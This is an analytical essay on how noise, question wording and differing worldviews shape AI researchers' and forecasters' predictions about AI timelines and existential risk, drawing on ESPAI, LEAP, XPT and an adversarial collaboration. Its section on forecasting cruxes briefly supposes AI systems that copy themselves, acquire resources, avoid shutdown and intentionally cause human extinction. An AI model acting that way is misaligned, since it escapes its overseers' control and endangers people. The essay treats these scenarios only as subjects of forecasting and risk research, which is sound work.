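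Bad questions can also produce unstable answers. *The Difference between Attitudes and Nonattitudes in the Mass Public* describes faulty measurement and non-attitudes as the two rival explanations. Converse's best reply to the measurement explanation was that people who had shown, unprompted, a particular interest in an issue gave much more stable answers to the same questions, so the questions worked for people who had something to say. He also estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side if asked twice, but he inferred this from how well their answers matched their votes rather than from a second interview.

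AI researchers resemble members of Congress when they answer questions about their own research, but some may be closer to Converse's public when they answer questions about the long-run future of humanity. In the 2023 ESPAI, 621 respondents said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example of the lowest option. Yet on average, 96% of the people shown an ordinary survey question answered it. Also, 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, as if an invention were less likely to exist by 2043 than by 2033. The organisers removed these answers as errors, but other respondents may have given equally hasty answers that happened to be consistent.

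Survey results can stay the same even if the respondents' individual views change. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median ESPAI respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty years. Similarly, if a thousand people each toss a coin repeatedly, about 500 will get heads each time, even though about half of them get a different result from the time before.

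### The BIN model

Noise is variation in judgments that is unrelated to the truth. To measure it, researchers must separate it from other causes of error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) develops the BIN model for this purpose and explains it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads.

Without any information about the tosses, the right forecast that two fair coin tosses will both land heads is always 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. These forecasts vary because they reflect real information about the outcome. Someone who sees no toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%. This is bias, a consistent error in one direction. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 50% or 0%,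 but this variation is noise. The noisy forecasts still average 25%, so the error can't be detected from the average alone.

The full model applies this idea to real events. It assumes that all the relevant signals add up to a number Z\*, and that the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression Z of that number. The three components are then:

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

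information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. If a forecaster's impressions contain no noise, all their variation reflects real signals, so the variance of the impressions equals the covariance and the third line is zero. Z\* is scaled so that information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing, to 1, for someone who knows everything. The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they were aware of these errors, they would correct them, and nobody could detect either from the forecasts.

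Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers had answered questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for the European Union by the end of 2011. The main analysis used forecasts made 30 days before each answer was known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better.

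Removing all the noise would have cut the ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by roughly 50%. Removing bias would have cut them by about 25%, and supplying the missing information would have removed the remaining 25%. A short course in probability was meant to correct biases such as neglecting base rates, but it improved individuals' scores almost entirely by reducing noise. Superforecasters were better informed than untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32 on the model's scale), but the difference in noise was larger (0.28 against 1.02). The researchers concluded that superforecasters' advantage came more from discipline than from unusual skill at interpreting the news.

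We can't assume that half of the error in AI forecasts is noise too. The tournament forecasters predicted events a month away, when much of the relevant information already existed. Someone forecasting AI in 2060 lacks decades of news, so missing information may account for far more of the error. The BIN model also needs many events with known outcomes, and there are none for human extinction or machines that outperform people at everything. Finally, the model counts any random variation unrelated to the outcome as noise, including an individual's fixed quirks, so its estimates don't measure how often people would change their own answers. The tournament does show that noise can be a major source of error even among motivated people who know their forecasts will be scored, an incentive ESPAI's respondents didn't have.

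### How wording changes AI forecasts

ESPAI randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions. The groups therefore differ only by chance, and each group's answers show roughly how the other would have answered the same version. If the groups' answers differ by too much to be chance, the difference must come from the questions.

The largest difference is between two ways of asking when machines will be able to do all human work. One version asks when unaided machines will be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asks when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first, or soon after it. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

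| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, a period of great progress in AI, the forecast date for all occupations moved later by 26 years. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so who happened to answer may account for some of the change. The gap between the columns is too large and too regular to be explained that way.

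The gap may not be a pure framing effect, because the two questions may not be logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. If so, their forecasts depended on what the survey had just brought to mind, which is also a kind of chance.

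A second comparison, between respondents who supplied years and those who supplied probabilities, is cleaner because the milestone stays the same. For the question about every task, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the first group gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the second gave the chances within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a settled forecast should give matching answers in either form, but the 50% date was about 2040 (17 years away) for the first group and about 2057 (34 years away) for the second. Earlier surveys also produced later dates when respondents supplied probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the organisers give them equal weight, which is partly why the well-known date is 2047.

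Answers about extinction changed less with the wording but were not fully consistent. The median was 5% on the main question, about future AI advances in general, but 10% when the question named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The second risk is part of the first, so it cannot be larger. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022, so it was not due to chance in one sample. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, had a median of 5%.

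Changing the form of the answer can have a far greater effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* describes an experiment that the institute published in 2023. When people estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. These people were college graduates, not AI experts, and Grace and colleagues think that researchers' training in mathematics might protect them somewhat from this effect. One of LEAP's researchers replied that very small probabilities are a special problem, and that a noisy survey can still contain signal. The reply is fair, but ESPAI also asks for percentages, and its median answer is also 5%. It would be useful to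 ask AI researchers for odds of "1 in X" too.

### What happened when LEAP asked the same people twice?

Experiments on wording compare groups, so they cannot show how much any one person's answer would change. LEAP provides some evidence on this. In it, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, about nine months apart, by dividing their probability among the levels of Nate Silver's ten-point scale. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average forecast stayed within one point for 74% of them, rose by more than that for 15% and fell by more than that for 11%.

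It would be wrong to conclude that 26% of the panel had answered at random, or that the other 74% had firm opinions. AI changed a great deal in those nine months, and sensible people change their forecasts when they learn something new. A change between two answers can come from learning or from noise in either answer. If these are unrelated, then:

variance of the changes = variance due to learning + 2 × variance of the noise

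The retest measures only the left-hand side, so many combinations of learning and noise would fit it equally well.

The retest still puts an upper limit on the noise. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, having 74% of them within one point implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Even if all the changes were noise and nobody had learned anything, the noise in a single answer would then have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how far apart the panelists were. If their forecasts also had a standard deviation of 0.6, the retest would look the same as if everyone had drawn a new answer at random from the panel's forecasts. If the forecasts were spread twice as widely, noise could account for at most a quarter of their variance.

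The directions of the changes don't show how much of the movement was chance either. About 40 people raised their forecasts by more than a point and about 29 lowered theirs. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a fifth of the time. But the average forecast rose among both experts and superforecasters, and the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. These shifts look more like a response to news than chance, although people can respond to the same news in opposite ways. A new model may convince one panelist that progress is rapid and disappoint another who expected a better one.

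The organisers could isolate noise by repeating a question before anything relevant had happened, but with AI even a few weeks may be too long to wait. When the second survey opened on 20 April 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the best AI systems could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Even two answers from the same survey period could therefore differ because of real news. A third round of answers would help, as it did for Converse. Learning accumulates, so it should move people's answers further from their first forecast over time, whereas noise alone would leave later answers no further from the first than the second answer was.

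*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also attributes roughly half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Neither half measures chance. Experts can disagree because of noise, but also because they have different evidence or lasting differences in how they think the world works, and each expert's own uncertainty may be entirely reasonable.

### What scatter proves about accuracy

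Even if we don't know why experts disagree, the amount of disagreement limits how accurate they can be. If one expert predicts 2030 and another 2100, they cannot both be close. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argued that individual predictions must often be wrong by many decades because they contradict one another, though their aggregate may still be informative. This limit on accuracy can be calculated exactly with a little algebra.

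Let x be one expert's forecast, m the mean of all the forecasts and t the true date. The expert's error can be split into two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now take the average over all the experts. The middle term disappears, because the distances above and below the mean always cancel out. What remains is:

average squared individual error = variance of the forecasts + squared error of the mean

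The last term cannot be negative, so the average squared error is at least as large as the variance, whatever caused the disagreement and whatever the true date turns out to be.

Suppose five experts predict 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2100. Their mean is 2054, and the forecasts lie 24, 19, 9, 6 and 46 years from it. The average of the squared distances, the variance, is 634, and its square root is about 25. The experts' root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, is therefore at least 25 years, and it is that low only if the true date is 2054. If the true date is 2035, one expert is exactly right, but the group's root-mean-square error is about 32 years. If the true date is 2100, the error is about 52 years.

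The bound applies to the group as a whole, so some members may still be very accurate, but an outsider cannot tell from the scatter which ones they are. The bound also depends heavily on extreme forecasts. Without the expert who said 2100, it would fall from 25 years to about 11. The bound shows that a typical date is a poor guide to what will happen, but it does not show that the experts were overconfident, because experts who give a date usually admit that they are unsure of it. Someone who says "2050, but it could easily be 2035 or 2070" has not made a foolish forecast if the answer is 2065.

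Answers to ESPAI's main question on extinction had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If a single probability were right for every respondent, the root-mean-square error of their answers would therefore be at least 23 points. But people with different information can be right to give different probabilities. In the coin game, a forecaster who had seen a head was right to say 50%, and one who had seen nothing was right to say 25%. AI researchers also have somewhat different information, so part of their scatter might exist even if they all reasoned perfectly. They can all read the published arguments about extinction, though, so private information seems unlikely to explain most of the scatter.

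### Does the noise cancel out?

Random errors tend to cancel when many people answer. If every forecast contains the same shared bias and some independent noise, the expected squared error of their average is:

shared bias² + variance of the noise / number of people

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 25 years. With 1,714 people, the number who answered the 2023 ESPAI question about every task, it would shift the average by only about 0.6 years. Averaging would not reduce a shared bias of 10 years. The team that developed the BIN model later used it to compare ways of combining forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise (*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*).

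A huge survey can measure researchers' average opinion very precisely, but that average can still be far from the truth. ESPAI's 2023 forecast has a narrower margin of error than its 2022 forecast, but Grace and colleagues explain that this is only because more people answered. Individual researchers did not agree more closely than before.

Framing effects do not cancel in a large sample, because each version of a question pushes everyone who answers it in the same direction. Two large groups of researchers who answered different versions gave average dates of about 2040 and 2057 for the same milestone. Whatever the true date is, at least one of those averages must be wrong by eight years or more, and more respondents would not help. Averaging the two results may help if their biases are opposite, but both could be too early or both too late.

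Noise can also bias the mean when answers have a lower limit. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people think the risk of extinction is 1%, and the other 10 have no opinion and pick a number between 0% and 100% at random. The random answers will average about 50%, which raises the group's mean to roughly 6%. They don't cancel out because there is far more room above 1% than below it. The median stays close to 1%. Random answers may therefore explain part of the gap between ESPAI's mean and its median, though not all of it, since many respondents are sincerely worried.

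Unstable answers can still be informative when there are many of them. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of calling a technology dangerous if it is dangerous, and a 40% chance if it is safe. Many would contradict themselves if asked again, and a single answer of "dangerous" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. But if 60 out of 100 independent experts call it dangerous, the combined ratio is 1.5^20, or about 3,300. Real experts influence one another, so their combined answers would be much weaker evidence. Stable answers can also be uninformative, as when someone forecasts "2050" every year whatever happens.

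ESPAI's respondents were not just guessing at random. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, describes how accurate the 2016 survey's short-range forecasts at first appeared, though its author became more doubtful after seeing the 2022 survey. Forecasts also changed after the rapid progress of 2023. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task in 37 years. A year later, it was 34 years, even using the version of the question that produces later dates.

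Comparing answers to the same question in different years avoids part of the framing problem. If a certain wording always adds ten years, it adds them to both surveys, so the difference between them doesn't change. Changes in ESPAI's dates are therefore probably better evidence than the dates themselves, but they don't show that researchers had become more accurate. The 2023 survey took place less than a year after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, and excitement could have moved thousands of forecasts in the same direction.

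## How much of the disagreement comes from different views of how the world works?

Experts can disagree because they trust different kinds of evidence or start from different assumptions about how fast the world can change. They may then understand one another perfectly and still give very different forecasts. This kind of disagreement is structured, meaning that experts fall into camps that persist even after they argue. If experts disagreed only because of noise, comparing notes should bring their forecasts closer together, since each would catch some of the others' mistakes and hear arguments they had missed.

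Such camps can keep disagreeing after sharing their evidence if they started from different priors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people must agree if they have the same prior and common knowledge of one another's probabilities and rationality. The paper also says that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful, and Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it. Suppose one person starts with odds of 1 to 999 and another with odds of 1 to 3, and both accept that a new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. Their odds become 2 to 999 and 2 to 3, so the second person's odds are still 333 times the first person's. That factor stays the same however much evidence they share, as long as they agree on the likelihood ratio of each piece. Overwhelming evidence would eventually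 push both probabilities close to 0% or 100%, but nobody has evidence like that about human extinction.

### Four months of persuasion

XPT gave experts and superforecasters incentives to persuade one another, including prizes for good explanations of their forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's forecasts. The groups disagreed about as much on AI catastrophe as on extinction, which is a narrower category. The median expert gave catastrophe a 12% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 2.13%, so the experts' odds were about six times as high, compared with eight times for extinction.

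Discussion did change how much people disagreed within each group. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of forecast dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among experts. On a related question, about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among experts. A few experts moving to very late dates could have caused these increases. Still, if debate had mainly removed noise, the spread should have fallen in both groups.

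Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because a wrong forecast for 2100 wouldn't embarrass anyone in their lifetime. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Someone who sincerely thinks AI will be harmless until it far surpasses people would answer the same way, so this pattern doesn't prove bias. The most worried participants also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. This is harder to explain without bias, and may mean that they had mostly discussed the subject with people who agreed with them.

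Another explanation is that the debate was too shallow. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. They might not have been able to absorb the subject in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

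The Forecasting Research Institute tested this objection in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

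Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI could be dangerous and questioned outside experts on AI risk. Both sides argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, in which the two summarised each other's views.

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the concerned group's median fell from about 333 times the sceptics' to about 208 times.

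Argument may not have caused even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to discuss regulation. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

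Opponents in other fields don't change each other's minds very often either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, and 24% reported no shift. The other 41% gave complicated answers, often that both theories had become more refined.

The institute chose people because their views were far apart, so 0.12% and 20% do not describe the range of opinion among experts in general. The median ESPAI respondent, at 5%, would have fit neither group. The project is more useful for finding out why people disagree. The researchers considered four explanations: the groups misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different views of the world in general.

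Misunderstanding looks like the weakest of these. In a survey at the end, both sides listed much the same arguments for the sceptical position: many things would have to go wrong, killing everybody is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They also largely agreed on what the arguments for concern were. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the study was small, some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without understanding why others find it convincing.

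### Would events before 2030 settle the argument?

If the two groups disagreed only about what AI would do in the next few years, time would settle the disagreement, so the researchers asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. From about 250 ideas, they selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put existential risk if it happened.

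The question expected to bring the most pairs of opponents closer together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The report uses a typical pair, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, as an example. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR did not find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Using a probability of 22%, between their two estimates, the expected gap after the question is settled is between 21 and 22 points. Settling one of the best cruxes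 available would therefore be expected to remove only about 5% of their disagreement.

This pair would come closer together only if nothing alarming happened. The median sceptic would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but thought the finding only 1% likely.

The expected effect was bound to be small for anyone who starts with a very low probability. A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%. The researchers also tested each crux separately, and several surprising events together might change minds far more than one would. The result therefore shows that neither side expected events before 2030 to end the dispute, but it doesn't rule out that they could.

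The median person in both groups would not have changed their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% until 2030, or if the government required tests of AI systems before their release, though both are familiar topics of debate. Participants disagreed about how they would respond to worldwide growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would have become more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought that such growth would show how powerful AI had become, and others that it would show that people could control powerful AI.

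### Near-agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

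The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, over a thousand years. The set included extinction because of AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the median probabilities that one of them would happen in each period:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
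| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of about 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. These figures are close, even though the two groups' odds on existential catastrophe this century differ by a factor of 200. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

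But the agreement is weaker than it looks. The sceptics' median for "none by 3023" was higher than the answers of three-quarters of the concerned group. Their medians for the three periods also add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate questions need not be consistent with each other. And we should expect people to have no settled opinion about the year 3023, so the two groups might give similar middling numbers without sharing a view of the future.

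The survey is more informative about where the groups' forecasts for this century differ. Both groups thought it unlikely that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being (2% for the concerned group and 4% for the sceptics). But the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. The sceptics doubted that AI systems would develop dangerous goals of their own and kill everyone within a few decades, but they were not optimistic about technology in general.

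### Different starting points

The remaining explanation is a difference in worldview. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and that events rarely unfold as a theory with many steps predicts. Concerned participants thought that AI differed too much from earlier technologies for past rates of change to be a useful guide. They preferred to compare the arrival of AI with the arrival of humans, after which many large mammals died out. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

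One concerned participant called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure", and a calculation with made-up figures shows how much the choice matters. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 90% chance, its probability is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of extinction. A person can therefore reach an estimate like the sceptics', or one even higher than the concerned group's, just by choosing which outcome needs the long chain of events, without any new facts about AI.

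The camps also disagreed about whom to believe. If, by 2030, at least three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the typical XPT superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. This makes it difficult for outsiders to avoid the dispute by deferring to trustworthy experts, because which experts are trustworthy depends partly on which camp is right.

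The researchers don't know why people reason differently. They mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes, and they noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines. If factors like these determine which side a person takes, even a forecast that doesn't change is poor evidence of what will happen.

Participants' ideas about what would change their overall position were also noisy, and much less stable than the position itself. The researchers asked twice about two incidents before 2030 in which AI would kill large and growing numbers of people. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% after such incidents. After about an hour's thought on a similar question, the figure was 17%, which was below the group's starting point.

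### Is the disagreement about AI or about its effects?

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, breaks down arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Two people who give different forecasts may disagree about how capable AI will become, a factual premise, or about what capable AI would do to the world, a causal one. The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) can separate these two kinds of disagreement.

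They questioned economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and gave each a probability. They also forecast the American economy in general and in each of the three scenarios. A consistent person's overall forecast of economic growth should then be:

growth = p(slow) × growth if slow + p(moderate) × growth if moderate + p(rapid) × growth if rapid

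Differences in the probabilities reflect disagreement about AI's capabilities, while differences in the growth rates reflect disagreement about its effects. In a simplified example, two economists both expect growth of 2% unless AI progress is rapid. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth, so the overall forecast is 2.2%. The other gives it a 40% chance and expects 7% growth, so the overall forecast is 4.0%, which is 1.8 points higher. If both used the average probability, 30%, but kept their own growth rates, their forecasts would still be 1.2 points apart. If both used the average growth rate, 5%, but kept their own probabilities, the gap would be 0.6 points. Two-thirds of their disagreement is therefore about effects and one-third about capabilities. A variance decomposition applies the same idea to a whole group by dividing the variance of its forecasts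 between the two sources.

Most of the disagreement in the real survey was about the effects of highly capable AI. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but they were much less sure, and disagreed much more, about what rapid progress would do to the economy. Forecasts varied much less between professions than within them, so a person's job was a poor guide to their forecast.

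The design may exaggerate the importance of effects, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030 while some of the economic forecasts extend to 2050. Two economists who imagine the same AI in 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and this would count as disagreement about effects. Even so, the result fits the adversarial collaboration, where the two groups agreed that powerful AI was coming this century but disagreed about what would follow. It is also discouraging for anyone who hopes experts can settle the matter by consulting other fields, because economists who disagree about what AI will do to the economy are already the specialists on that question, whereas foreign-policy experts who disagree about how cheap AI will become can ask engineers.

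### Is a divided field a warning sign?

Yudkowsky and Soares find the lack of consensus alarming. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that experts in a mature technical field don't normally disagree this much about how a machine will behave. They say an immature field is usually safe because it can't yet build anything very powerful. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, could not have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies "grow" their systems by training them, and can make them more powerful without understanding how they work. If physicists were setting off larger and larger explosions while they argued about the basics, their disagreement would not be reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement does not establish the book's thesis, and recommend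 that readers judge the arguments for themselves.

Disagreement among experts is good evidence that a field is immature, but weak evidence of danger. If an immature field stays divided 90% of the time and a mature one 20% of the time, division has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of immaturity. But a young science like AI research is likely to be immature whether or not the danger is real. Suppose the chance that it is immature at this stage is 90% if the danger is real and 80% if it is not. The chance of seeing a divided field is then 83% in the first case and 76% in the second, a ratio of only 1.09. Outsiders can also tell that the field is immature without looking at the disagreement, because AI developers can't explain in detail how their systems work. Powerful technology that nobody understands may well be dangerous, but this argument would be just as strong if all the experts agreed.

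A sceptic can find the same disagreement mildly reassuring. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, practically every scientist in the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic. If scientists agreed about that real danger, the lack of agreement about AI might suggest that its danger is less real. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nuclear war means the deliberate use of weapons built to destroy cities, while the dispute about AI is mostly over what machines might do against their makers' wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares could also reply that scientists recognised the nuclear danger because they understood the bomb, and that nobody understands AI well enough for everybody to agree, even if the danger is real.

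A divided field has reached no consensus, either of alarm or of reassurance. If a real danger had a 30% chance of producing general alarm by now, and real safety had the same chance of producing general reassurance, the field would have a 70% chance of being divided in both cases (ignoring mistaken consensus). The division would then be no evidence either way. Someone who thinks danger would have produced alarm more easily than safety would have produced reassurance should be slightly reassured by the division, and someone who thinks the opposite should be slightly alarmed. Nobody has good figures for either, so the ratio between the chances of a divided field in the two cases should stay near 1. The page has better support for its claim that a lack of consensus is no evidence that things are fine.

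### What camps mean for an outsider

A larger survey reduces noise, but it doesn't show which camp is right. Suppose everyone in a field puts the risk of catastrophe at either 0.12% or 20%. The mean is about 10% if half the respondents come from each camp, and about 4% if only a fifth come from the worried camp. More respondents would only give a more precise estimate of each camp's size. An outsider can still average the two forecasts to express uncertainty between them, but the weights should depend on how plausible each view of the world is, and popularity is a poor measure of plausibility.

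Outsiders may be able to learn more from future events than the camps expect to. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities described earlier, and the median sceptic gave 1%. If an outsider treats these as the predictions of two rival models of the world, the finding would be 25 times as likely under the concerned group's model. An outsider who started out undecided would then raise the probability of that model from 50% to 96% if METR found the abilities. If METR had not found them by 2030, the probability would fall only to 43%. Even a question that neither side thought relevant to extinction can help. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the American government would require safety tests of AI by 2030, and the sceptics gave 10%, so the outcome will show which group better understood how governments react.

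But these calculations treat each camp's beliefs as a package, and a group can be right about governments or shutdown tests and wrong about extinction. Neither camp has been clearly more accurate so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

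## Have experts' AI forecasts been accurate, and does accuracy show whom to believe?

When camps of experts can't persuade one another, an outsider can still compare how well each has predicted so far. By late 2026, enough forecasts could be checked to make this comparison. Most groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, and on XPT's AI questions the experts had come closer than the superforecasters. But people who predicted recent events well disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so an outsider can't settle that question by adopting the best forecasters' opinions.

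### The first results from XPT

The 38 settled questions were the first of XPT's 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* picks out four AI results that most participants had thought unlikely. Three are scores on tests for language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to what happened:

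| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Neither group did well, but the superforecasters did worse. The four results were not independent, because language models generally improved faster than expected, which helps to explain all four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of about 65. If the four were certain to happen together or not at all, the ratio would be no more than about 4.

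The experts' advantage disappeared when the organisers scored all the subjects together. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they study. Their forecasts would then be more accurate when the technology advances quickly and less accurate when it doesn't, even if they had no special insight into which will happen.

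Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, roughly level with the bottom 3% of the field.

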